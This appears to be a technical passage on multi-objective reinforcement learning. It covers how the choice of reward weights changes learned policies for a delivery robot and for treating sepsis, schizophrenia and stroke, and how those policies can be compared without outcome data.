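Designers rarely start with a complete list of policies, but they can also use the straight lines to choose which weight to train at next. Suppose they train at w = 0.2 and get Fast, which scores 0.78 there, then train at w = 0.5 and get Medium, which scores 0.70. The two lines cross at w = 1/3, where both policies score 0.70, so the designers train there next.

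Some policy the designers haven't found might do better at that point. Its score would also be a straight line, and it can't exceed 0.78 at w = 0.2 or 0.70 at w = 0.5, because the designers already have the best policies there. So it can't exceed 0.744 at w = 1/3. The designers can check for such a policy with one more training run at w = 1/3. If the run finds nothing better than 0.70, the map from 0.2 to 0.5 is complete, because any policy that beat Fast between 0.2 and 1/3 would have to beat it at one of those two weights. If the run finds something better, the designers repeat the step at the new crossings.

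This takes three weights, while the sweep used six and located the breakpoint only to within 0.04. It depends on good training, because if a run can fall short of the best score by 0.02, every upper bound in the argument rises by 0.02.

With more than two outcomes, each breakpoint becomes a boundary between regions of weights. When the designers added smoothness as a third outcome and fixed the throughput weight at 1, Fast scored 0.9 + 0.3c + 0.4s and Medium scored 0.7 + 0.7c + 0.6s, where c and s are the weights on clearance and smoothness. The scores are equal along the line 2c + s = 1, and Medium scores higher above it. At the nominal weights, 2c + s is 0.7. Raising the clearance weight alone brings it to 0.95, raising the smoothness weight alone brings it to 0.8, and raising both brings it to 1.05. The one-at-a-time sweep missed the change to Medium because it never raised both weights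 together.

A policy's lead over any other policy is also linear in the weights, so a policy that is best at every corner of the allowed region is best everywhere inside it. If one policy appears best at every corner but training at the centre finds a clearly better one, training must have failed at one or more of the corners.

### Working backwards through time

A task with several decisions has too many policies to list. A rule that assigns one of five drugs to each of 100 kinds of patient can take 5¹⁰⁰ forms. Lizotte and colleagues' algorithm builds the whole curve without listing every policy, by working back from the last decision to the first.

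At the last decision, each available action's expected score is a straight line in the weight. In each state, the algorithm takes the highest line at each weight, as in the robot's map. It stores only the breakpoints and the scores there, because the curve is straight between them.

The algorithm then moves back one decision. Suppose the robot is choosing a route, and one route is equally likely to end in a busy or a quiet street. In the busy street, it has the four choices in the table. In the quiet street, it can hurry, scoring 0.9 on throughput and 0.7 on clearance, or stroll, scoring 0.6 and 0.8. The breakpoint between these two choices is w = 3/4. The future value of the route is the average of the two streets' curves. This average is also piecewise linear, with the breakpoints of both curves, here 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4. The algorithm computes the average at those weights, adds the reward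 for the route itself, and does the same for every other route. It then keeps the highest curve at each weight, which can add breakpoints where two routes' curves cross. Repeating these steps back to the first decision gives the best value and action for every weight.

In the worst case, the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the method is practical for a short course of treatment but not for a robot that acts ten times a second. With five actions and 100 states, the last decision has up to 4 breakpoints per state, so the averages one step earlier have up to 400. Choosing among five such averages can add four more in each of the 401 intervals those breakpoints create. The recommended action tends to change at only some of the breakpoints. In their drug data, Lizotte and colleagues found that the recommended drug was mostly the same on neighbouring pieces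 of the curve.

Patients don't fall into a few distinct states, so the method uses regression to predict later value from measurements such as symptom severity. The prediction for one patient is a weighted sum of the curves of all the patients in the data, and some of those regression weights can be negative. A convex curve multiplied by a negative number bends downwards, so the estimated curve may no longer be convex. Earlier exact methods relied on convexity and can't represent such a curve, but this one can because it stores the values at the breakpoints. Without convexity, the shortcut in the previous subsection is also unreliable, because estimated values between two tested weights can lie above the line that joins them, and 0.744 would no longer be an upper limit.

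### Which preferences suit each drug

For each drug, Lizotte and colleagues compute the range of preferences for which it is the best choice, a method they call "inverse preference elicitation". A doctor and patient can then look at these ranges together, instead of the patient stating a preference and receiving a single recommendation. If the patient's preference is near the boundary between two drugs' ranges, those drugs are about equally good by these measures, and the choice can rest on something else, such as cost or how often the patient has to take a pill.

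They applied this to the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness, an 18-month American study of schizophrenia treatment. The trial randomly assigned each patient one of five drugs. Patients could later switch to a second drug, which the trial chose at random from a list that depended on why the first had failed. One reward measured symptoms at the end of a patient's time in the study, and the other measured body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. Both were percentiles, so with equal reward weights, one percentile of symptoms and one percentile of body mass index count equally.

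| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only body mass counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine, perphenazine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | One of three other drugs, analysed as a group | None |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone for milder symptoms | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

For patients whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms, clozapine was the best choice unless they strongly preferred to avoid weight gain. However, clozapine is much more toxic than the other drugs, and doctors regarded it as a last resort. The analysis did not directly account for toxicity because it was not one of the two rewards.

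Quetiapine was never best in either analysis that considered it separately, whatever the patient's symptoms or preferences. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that such results could help a health service decide which drugs to stock. However, when they added quality of life as a third reward, no first drug was dominated for every patient. A finding that a drug is never best therefore holds only for the outcomes included, and leaving one out can eliminate a good option. The analysis also did not correct for missing data or report uncertainty, so a drug that came second everywhere may have lost by less than the estimation error.

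### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Some sensible options are not best under any weights, even though no single alternative beats them on every outcome. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) gives the example of two extreme drugs that score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two outcomes and a moderate drug that scores (4.9, 4.9). With equal weights, the extreme drugs score 5 and the moderate drug scores 4.9. With any other weights, one of the extreme drugs scores even higher. A weighted sum therefore never selects the moderate drug, even though many patients would choose it.

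When the points are plotted with one outcome on each axis, a weighted sum can reach only those on the outer edge of their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around them. The moderate drug sits slightly inside the hull. The robot's Medium policy would too if it scored 0.55 on both outcomes instead of 0.7. Its weighted score would then be 0.55 at every weight, while the better of Fast and Slow never scores below 0.6, so Medium would never win. Clearance would jump from 0.3 to 0.9 at w = 1/2, where Fast and Slow tie. A designer could easily conclude that no compromise exists, and a finer sweep of the weights wouldn't correct the mistake.

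One reply is that choosing between policies at random can replace the missing compromise. If the robot picked Fast or Slow with equal probability before each trip, it would average 0.6 on both outcomes and beat the weaker Medium. Kubo and colleagues note that when a problem has finitely many states and actions and policies may act at random, the attainable average outcomes form a convex shape with flat faces. So if policies are judged by their average outcomes, a mixture of the policies that are best under a weighted sum can match any policy the weighted sum misses.

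This is reassuring only if averages are what people care about. A pedestrian who meets the robot on a Fast trip gets a clearance of 0.3, whatever the average is. Similarly, a patient who gets one of two extreme drugs by lottery has not received moderate treatment. Counting very close passes as a separate outcome could make the steady policy best for some weights.

Lizotte and Laber instead keep every action that no other action beats on all outcomes at once. This doesn't assume that preferences are linear, and it lets patients change their preferences between the first drug and the second, as they might after living with the side effects. But the value of a first drug then depends on which later policy the patient follows, and in one part of the trial data more than 10¹²⁴ later policies were possible. Lizotte and Laber kept only the 1,213 that their regression model could have produced for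 some reward, and finding them took less than a minute.

On the same trial, the weighted-sum method left patients an average of 2.26 first drugs to choose from, taking all preferences together. The new method left 4.14 out of five. A stricter version, which keeps a drug only if it holds up under every later policy considered, left 2.56. It also ignored differences of less than 2.5 percentiles, on the grounds that a doctor would. Lizotte and Laber prefer methods that leave more choice, other things being equal. That is reasonable when the doctor knows the patient, but a list of four of the five drugs doesn't help much with the decision. It mostly shows that the outcome data rule out few drugs until someone states a preference.

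A third approach replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear score. Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of a rule that judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. They prove that, in finite problems where policies can choose actions at random, each set of positive weights has a single best outcome, and that this outcome changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. If the robot were judged by the unsmoothed rule, with a perfect score of 1 as the ideal, moving w from 0.32 to 0.34 would raise average clearance only from about 0.54 to 0.56.

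The robot would do this by using Medium on 59% of trips at the first weight and 64% at the second, and Fast on the rest, so pedestrians would still meet one policy or the other. With a non-linear score, the weights also no longer set a fixed exchange rate between clearance and throughput. Under a weighted sum, w = 1/3 means that 0.1 of clearance is worth 0.05 of throughput everywhere, which stakeholders can discuss.

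### Policies that take the weights as an input

Exact curves can't be computed for a robot with cameras and a neural network. Designers can instead train a weight-conditioned policy, a single network that receives the weights along with the state. During training, the algorithm usually draws new weights for each episode and rewards the network according to them. Afterwards the designers can enter any weights and watch what the policy does, without retraining. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses this approach for trucks, with safety, time and energy as the outcomes. The goal is to find a convex coverage set, the smallest set of policies that includes a best one for every weight. For the delivery robot, that set is Fast, Medium and Slow.

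Researchers usually don't know how close such a network comes to the true optimum, but Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose a task simple enough to solve exactly. A particle moves along a line to a target, and the reward trades travel time against fuel. Because they knew the reward function, they could reuse each recorded step several times with different weights. The trained policy behaved sensibly over most of the range, using more fuel and arriving sooner as the weight on time rose, but it was never quite optimal. At low weights on time, the best plan is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake, but the network accelerated more gently instead. The error was worst with no weight on time, when the best plan is to stay still. The network kept up a small acceleration, burning fuel without ever reaching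 the target.

Breakpoints are particularly difficult for a network because its output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, while the robot's best policy switches abruptly at w = 1/3. Near that weight, the network will probably produce a policy between Fast and Medium, which may not be as good as either. The designers would then see clearance rise gradually and could miss the breakpoint.

A network can also ignore the weights it is given. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three video games and tested them at 30 evenly spaced weight settings. They compared a weight-conditioned agent with agents that had no weight input. Hypervolume, a standard measure, is the amount of outcome space that an agent's results cover. An agent that couldn't respond to the weights had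 the highest hypervolume in two of the three games.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a rank correlation between each weight and the return on the outcome it weights. A value of 1 means the return always rises with the weight.

| Game | Rank correlation for each of three outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Battle arena | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |

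In Snake, giving one outcome more weight generally led to less of it. As in a sweep, perfect training should rule this out, so a strongly negative correlation suggests that the agent is failing to optimise for the weights it receives. de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. Checking the correlation takes little compute and is worth doing for every outcome, especially the safety outcome, but it doesn't detect jumps. A policy whose clearance jumps at w = 1/3 and is flat elsewhere can still have a high rank correlation.

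Another failure comes from a shortcut that some methods take in training. They relabel old experience with the trade-off the agent happened to achieve, as though that had been the request, instead of reusing it with randomly drawn weights. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with four algorithms on a set of simulated control tasks. Relabeling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations and better in one. For example, a simulated hopping robot that falls over after a brief shuffle has achieved some ratio of speed to energy that nobody requested. After enough relabelled falls, the network has learned about only a narrow range of weights.

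The standard relabelling formula replaces negative outcomes with zero before turning them into weights. This is more worrying for safety work, because an outcome that is never positive, such as a collision penalty, gets a weight of zero in every relabelled example. Rescaling each outcome to a common range removed most of the resulting damage. For the rest, Bonin and colleagues blended 75% of the requested weight with 25% of the achieved one, which brought 16 of the 19 damaged combinations back to normal. The share of weight settings at which the policy earned less than 90% of its normal score fell from 69% to 6%.

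In a sensitivity analysis, a weight-conditioned policy is best used to find the weights that need closer study. The designers can scan hundreds of weights in the time that one training run takes, plot every outcome and look for steep changes. They can also cross-score the network's settings, as they would the separate runs in a sweep, to find the ones that failed. Before relying on the results, they should train separate policies on both sides of each suspected breakpoint and at the ends of the range.

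### How much simulation all the weights need

Covering every weight sounds as if it should need far more data than covering one, but in theory the difference is small. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, counts queries to a simulator. Each query names a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state. The designers know the reward for each outcome but haven't chosen the weights. Wang asks how many queries guarantee, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best for every set of weights at once. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the answer is

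(S·A·H³ / ε²) · min{S, log(e·m)}

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of outcomes and H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the planning horizon in steps. The part in brackets is the known number of samples needed to learn for one fixed reward. Covering all the weights multiplies it by about 2.6 for five outcomes and 4.9 for fifty. The multiplier never exceeds S, however many outcomes there are. Wang also proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

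Earlier bounds grew in proportion to the number of outcomes. One of them, in *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020), is for an agent that has to explore by playing whole episodes, so its totals aren't directly comparable with Wang's.

The designers sample every state-action pair equally often in a single round, and can then plan for any weights without going back to the simulator. The guarantee still holds for weights they pick after looking at the results, which is how people choose weights in practice. Training only for each outcome on its own would not be enough. For example, if three actions are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on two outcomes, the third is best when the outcomes are weighted equally but is not best for either outcome alone.

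The formula isn't useful for choosing how many simulator queries to run. With γ = 0.99, H³ is already a million, and a robot with cameras has far too many states to sample one by one. The formula also assumes the simulator is accurate, and extra queries can't correct one that isn't. Suppose Fast's true clearance is 0.2 but the simulator gives 0.3. The true breakpoint between Fast and Medium is then w = 0.29, and the map gives the wrong robot for any weight between 0.29 and 0.33.

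## Comparing the resulting policies without outcome data

A weight map or a sweep produces a short list of policies and their scores on the measured outcomes, but no count of the people each would hurt. Designers can still compare the policies' actions, their scores under every candidate objective, how often they come close to an accident, their performance in a simulator and experts' opinions of their decisions. These comparisons are better at exposing a bad policy than at confirming a good one. Much of the experience with them comes from medicine, where doctors can't test a learned treatment policy by trying it on patients and counting the deaths.

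### Changing one decision at a time in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is organ failure brought on by the body's reaction to an infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much a learned dosing policy depends on its designers' decisions. They used records from 7,956 patients' first 72 hours in intensive care. Every hour, the policy picks one of five levels of each treatment, from none to the top quarter of the doses doctors gave, giving 25 possible combinations.

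Lu and colleagues started from a baseline close to earlier published work and changed one thing at a time: the reward, the length of the time step, the network that summarises a patient's history, or whether that history includes past treatment. They trained each version with five seeds, kept the policy with the highest estimated value, and counted how often it recommended each dose for patients held out of training. They measured only how much the policy changed because, they stress, "there is no ground truth available" for deciding which version is best.

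The baseline reward uses a model that predicts the patient's short-term risk, the chance of dying within 30 days. The reward for each hour is the fall in the predicted log-odds of death over that hour. If the predicted risk drops from 20% to 15%, the reward is about +0.35. This has the form of potential-based shaping, so without discounting, the hourly rewards add up to the fall in log-odds between the first hour and the last.

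The long-term reward depends on how the patient did later:

U = log(1 + (M − Y)/C) if the patient lived at least a year

U = log(1 + H/8,760) if the patient died sooner

Y is the patient's SOFA score at the end of the stay, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24. M is the worst possible score, and H is the number of hours survived. The constant C sets how much organ function counts relative to survival. At C = 10, the reward is 1.10 for a one-year survivor who finished the stay with a SOFA score of 4 and 0.69 for one who finished with 14. At C = 100, the rewards are 0.18 and 0.10, so organ function hardly matters.

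This formula, from the paper's first version, fails the preference-ordering check. A patient who dies after six months gets a reward of log 1.5, or 0.41, whatever the value of C. At C = 100, a setting Lu and colleagues tested, no survivor can get more than 0.22. The formula may be a misprint, since they describe a large C as making survival time all that matters. If the training code used it, the policy at C = 100 was trained on a reward that ranks death at six months above survival.

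Every long-term reward led to a more aggressive policy than the short-term one. At C = 100 the policy gave the highest fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline and 10% for the doctors. The long-term policies also changed considerably with C and varied much more between seeds than under the short-term reward. Part of that instability may come from the training. Runs with long-term rewards stopped after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, and Lu and colleagues chose among their seeds using the learner's value estimates because their usual estimator didn't work for these rewards.

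The short-term reward was hardly stable either.

| Policy | No vasopressor | Highest vasopressor dose | No fluid | Highest fluid dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Baseline | 40% | 16% | 68% | 13% |
| Baseline, range across seeds | 27–48% | 8–23% | 61–75% | 6–14% |
| Different history network | 23% | 17% | 61% | 8% |
| Past treatment left out | 0% | 13% | 0% | 38% |

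With the reward and everything else fixed, changing the random seed moved the share of decisions without a vasopressor from 27% to 48%. These policies treated patients quite differently but had similar estimated values, so the training gave no way to tell which was better. Keeping the seed with the highest estimate, as Lu and colleagues did, is therefore close to picking one at random.

Some plainly bad policies also had higher estimated values than the baseline. When the patient's history left out past treatment, the policies gave drugs or fluids at practically every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. Their average estimated value was 3.7, against 2.9 for the baseline. With the other history network, the figures were 9.8 and 3.6. The scores may not be on the same scale, because the risk model behind the reward uses the same summary of the patient's history. Still, a designer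 who chose the version with the highest estimated value would have picked one that gave maximum doses most of the time.

Counting actions is easy and needs no assumptions about what the actions cause, but totals hide who receives each dose. The baseline's overall fluid use looks much like the doctors', but Lu and colleagues found a serious problem when they split the patients by severity. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. For the sickest patients, doctors commonly gave the highest doses of both treatments and the policies rarely did. Splitting the counts can reveal problems only in groups that somebody thinks to check, and small groups give noisy counts. The robot's designers could split their counts in the same way for children, wheelchair users and people walking dogs.

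### Scoring every policy under every objective

The designers can also use the outcomes they recorded to score every policy under every candidate objective. The table below does this for the robot, with the clearance weight w set to the bottom, middle and top of its defensible range.

| Policy | w = 0.2 | w = 0.35 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
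| Slow | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Stop-and-go | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scores are comparable only within a column of the table, because each column uses a different objective. Training at w = 0.2 produces Fast, which scores 0.78 under that objective, and training at w = 0.5 produces Medium, which scores 0.70 under its own, but these two scores don't show that Fast is better. Fast scores 0.08 higher than Medium at w = 0.2 and 0.10 lower at w = 0.5, and the table doesn't show which weight to use.

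Candidate objectives with different terms have scales that don't match. The designers can then add a row to the table for a familiar policy, such as a human operator driving the robot by remote control, and report how far each policy scores above or below it in each column.

All twenty columns are built from the same two measurements, throughput and clearance, so a policy that does well in all of them has been tested only on those two. Stop-and-go does worse than Medium in every column, but it could still be the safest of the four policies if pedestrians mostly get hurt when the robot is moving as they step out and if Stop-and-go is usually standing still at that moment.

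### Why off-policy evaluation can't choose the reward

The robot's designers can fill in the table by running each policy. In medicine, designers have to use off-policy evaluation instead. A common method is weighted importance sampling, which *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses for intensive-care policies. In its simplest form it is

V(π) = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

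Gᵢ is the return in patient i's record. The weight ρᵢ is the probability that the policy π would have made all the decisions in that record, divided by the probability that the doctors would have.

The policy enters this formula only through ρ, and the reward only through G. Changing the reward therefore changes the value of the same policy on the same records. Off-policy evaluation can fill in a column of the cross-scoring table, but someone has to choose the reward for that column first. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls direct comparisons between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed".

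Researchers sometimes compare policies by values estimated under different rewards, although such values aren't normally comparable. In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri trained one sepsis policy on a reward for survival and another on the same kind of reward plus a penalty for low blood pressure. The lower bounds on the estimated values were 86.01 and 88.64, and they conclude that the blood-pressure reward led to the better policy. The second reward appears to differ only by the penalty, so removing it could only raise that policy's 88.64. Taken at face value, these results imply that the blood-pressure policy also beats the survival policy on survival alone. That is more likely a sign that training on the survival reward failed to find the best policy for that reward than evidence about which objective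 is right.

The ranking of seven policies by Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, is harder to interpret. They built seven rewards from changes in organ-failure scores, blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time, and trained a policy on each using records of 14,012 patients. They estimated each policy's value and converted it into a death rate, using a curve of how mortality fell as value rose in past records. The estimated death rates ran from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the doctors. The policy with the lowest rate was trained on the reward that combined blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time.

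The conversion puts every policy on one familiar scale, but the values going into the curve still depend on a reward, apparently a different one for each policy, and a curve fitted to one reward's values doesn't apply to another's. Two of the results are also in the wrong order for a falling curve, since a value of −0.0284 became 14.5% and the slightly higher −0.0253 became 14.7%, though the gap is within the margin of error. The curve also describes which patients died, and patients in high-value states are mostly less ill already, so a higher value on the curve doesn't show that a policy's treatments would save anyone.

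Yu and Huang's policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than doctors did. Lu and colleagues' baseline gave vasopressors in 60% of decisions, compared with 16% for doctors. Both used records from the MIMIC-III hospital database and learned from changes in the patient's condition, yet they imply opposite changes to doctors' use of a dangerous drug.

One way to reduce the dependence on weights is to evaluate a recorded outcome on its own. If G is 1 for a patient who died and 0 otherwise, the formula estimates the policy's death rate and needs no weights. *medR* (2026) partly does this by keeping mortality out of the reward and using it to judge the policies afterwards. It argues that survival is a noisy signal for training, since a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care. The same noise affects the judging. Judging by mortality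 alone also gives every other outcome zero weight, which is defensible in sepsis but less so in the choice between schizophrenia drugs.

Even with a single agreed outcome, the estimate of a policy's value can be badly wrong. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the patients' records, which contain most of the deaths, get weights near zero. The estimated value then comes mostly from patients who were never in much danger, so it is excellent.

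### A policy that improved stroke care under one reward and not another

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on the reward when the sample is large. The data covered decisions about drugs that prevent blood clots for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the real one. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the future reward of a fixed policy. The table shows the estimated gain over the doctors' decisions for policies trained and evaluated on different rewards.

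| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after 3 months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability after 3 months, relative to prognosis on arrival | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, with early worsening also relative to prognosis | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability after 1 year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability after 1 year, relative to prognosis on arrival | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

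The highly significant improvement in the second row is probably an error in which the evaluation credited the policy with differences in how ill the patients had been. The adjusted rewards subtract the disability that a separate model predicts using the patient's condition on arrival. That condition is fixed before any drug is given, so the subtraction should change both policies' values equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But the gap vanished in the one-year comparison, which is the cleaner of the two because little else in the reward differs.

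The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, at most 27% by Rhee's estimate. The gain would be small even without the adjustment. One step on the seven-step disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units, so the largest unadjusted gain is 8% of a step.

Rhee also found that the learner's own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation across about 450 training runs. Lu and colleagues used the learner's own estimates to choose among seeds for the long-term rewards, so that choice was probably close to arbitrary.

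Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of off-policy estimator where possible, along with the effective sample size, the distance between the policy and current practice, and the share of decisions without reliable support in the records. When the estimators disagree, Zhao says to report the disagreement as a result. This is sound advice, but two estimators that agree may share a flaw, since neither would account for a variable that the hospital never recorded or detect a reward that measures the wrong thing.

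### Agreement with current practice

Designers can also compare each policy's decisions with those of the people who do the job now. This comparison is useful in fields such as medicine and professional driving, where people's usual decisions are at least reasonable, so a large departure from them should be explained. High agreement is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how the designers measure it.

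Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on 47,144 intensive-care stays to choose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. The reward for one policy penalised only pain, while the reward for the other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight. On average, both policies chose doses close to the doctors', as expected, because the training penalised departures from the recorded doses.

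The agreement score was 1 minus the average difference in dose, measured as a fraction of the largest dose on record. This makes high scores easy to get. If the average hourly dose is 5% of the largest one, a policy that never gives the drug would score 95%.

Romero-Hernández and Camara then compared each patient's treatment with the two policies. Patients treated more like the pain-only policy were more likely to die (a rank correlation of 0.119), and those treated more like the pain-and-mortality policy were less likely to die (−0.316). The two policies had nearly the same average agreement but still differed, most of all for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy gave these patients more opioids and less propofol (a sedative), and the other policy did the opposite.

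A positive correlation between the pain-only policy and mortality would not show that the policy would kill people. Romero-Hernández and Camara found that its doses resembled those doctors give to patients with more illnesses, who die more often whatever their sedation. The policy could therefore correlate with mortality simply because it treats everyone like a very ill patient. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of bias and describe their results as preliminary associations. They compared only two settings of the weights, zero and ten, so the study can't show where between them the policy's behaviour changed.

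Tan and colleagues use a more careful version of the same idea. They trained sepsis policies on four rewards, three of them conventional formulas and one based on a language model's ratings of discharge summaries. They then measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from each policy's recommendations and related that distance to the patient's outcomes, adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. The outcome measures do not depend on the rewards' scales, so the policies can be compared directly. Greater distance from any of the policies was associated with higher mortality, and the association was about equally strong for the survival and discharge-summary policies. Distance from the discharge-summary policy was associated with the largest loss of days free of organ support, 0.84 days in the first week for each standard deviation of distance.

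As a check, they included a policy that chose doses at random, and its distance from actual treatment had little consistent relation to outcomes, which rules out the crudest kind of artefact. A harder test would be a policy that always gives small doses. Patients who received small doses were mostly less ill, so this policy would probably look excellent unless the adjustment for severity were nearly perfect. The same doubt applies to the finding that patients treated unlike the discharge-summary policy received more drugs and fluids. If that policy recommends little treatment, patients whose treatment differed from it would almost necessarily have received more.

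### How well near misses predict crashes

For vehicles and robots, the usual substitute for injury data is a surrogate safety measure. The best known is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. A robot 3 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 1.5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. Near misses are frequent enough to compare policies after days of driving instead of decades, but the comparison is reliable only to the extent that near misses predict crashes.

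*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane et al., 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after allowing for road type, lanes and ramps, but the relation was much stronger in Virginia (a coefficient of 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A designer who calibrated the measure in one state and used it in the other would misestimate the effect by a factor of about ten.

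This study compares roads, but the designers need to compare policies on the same roads. A junction where everyone brakes hard is probably dangerous, but a car that brakes harder than others there may be the one that avoids the crash. Designers who rank policies by hard braking could therefore penalise the more alert policy.

Position papers and reviews in the field express similar caution. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) argues that near-miss measures can rank encounters by severity but can't give the absolute risk of a crash. Many encounters with a time-to-collision under 1.5 seconds end harmlessly, and the paper finds no consensus on which threshold between 1 and 2.5 seconds marks danger. Statistical methods can extrapolate from the closest near misses to crashes, but they rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the rarest events. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed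 Safety Control* (2026) treats a measure's validity as specific to the scenario, so one that works for cars following each other may not work for a robot crossing a pedestrian's path.

The number of near-crashes counted in the same driving data can depend on how a near-crash is defined. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several definitions. One requires braking and sideways acceleration together, while another accepts any one of several signs, such as following within 0.6 seconds of the car ahead. The choice of definition could also reverse a ranking. If, per 100 km, Medium had 12 encounters with a time-to-collision under 2 seconds and 3 under half a second, while Slow had 15 and 1, Medium would look safer at the first threshold and Slow at the second. The designers should count at several thresholds and report any reversal.

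Analysts should also avoid judging a policy by a surrogate that its own reward contains. Training on clearance rewards any behavior that raises average clearance, including behavior that does nothing for safety, so high clearance afterwards is weak evidence of safety. A measure not used in training, such as how often pedestrians change course or stop, is a more independent test.

### Simulators and expert reviewers

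A simulator lets a policy's actions affect the patient, which fixed records cannot do. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains treatment policies on fixed records and then runs them on simulated patients. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses a simulator for policies that wean patients off heart pumps, because the data were too sparse for importance sampling. That simulator is a neural network trained on patient data, so sparse records remain a problem. The network has little basis for predicting responses to treatments that doctors seldom tried, and the evaluation of a policy that departs from practice will depend largely on those predictions.

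Driving simulators have better physics, but Li, Cao and colleagues point out that they usually vary each condition independently. Suppose a slippery road, a late-braking driver and poor visibility each occur in 1% of simulated trips. If they vary independently, all three coincide once in a million trips. On real roads, heavy rain causes both slippery roads and poor visibility, so the combination may be a hundred times as common. A simulator can therefore match average traffic closely and still miss most of the situations in which a fast policy and a cautious one would have different crash rates. The designers should report how often each dangerous combination occurred in the tests, because total simulated distance doesn't show this.

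Experts can spot faults that no metric was designed to catch. For example, a doctor would immediately reject a policy that gives vasopressors every hour. Experts are also fairly consistent when they judge what happened. In Tan and colleagues' study, three clinicians read 150 discharge summaries and rated how well each patient's course had gone on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.917, where 1 is perfect. Judging a treatment that nobody gave is harder. Experts can say whether it looks reasonable, but this tends to favour policies that resemble their own habits, and consistent ratings could reflect a shared habit. The robot's designers could show reviewers pairs of clips from situations where the policies act differently, without naming the policies. This would use the reviewers' time better than showing them typical trips, on which Fast and Medium may look the same.

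### Where the policies agree

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies trained under many different settings recommend the same action. A designer could then extract a partial policy, such as a rule for one kind of patient, and leave other decisions to doctors. Medical experts would assess whether the rule is plausible, and epidemiologists would estimate its effect with more stable methods than reinforcement learning. This lets a sensitivity analysis produce something useful even when no complete policy is robust to the changes in settings.

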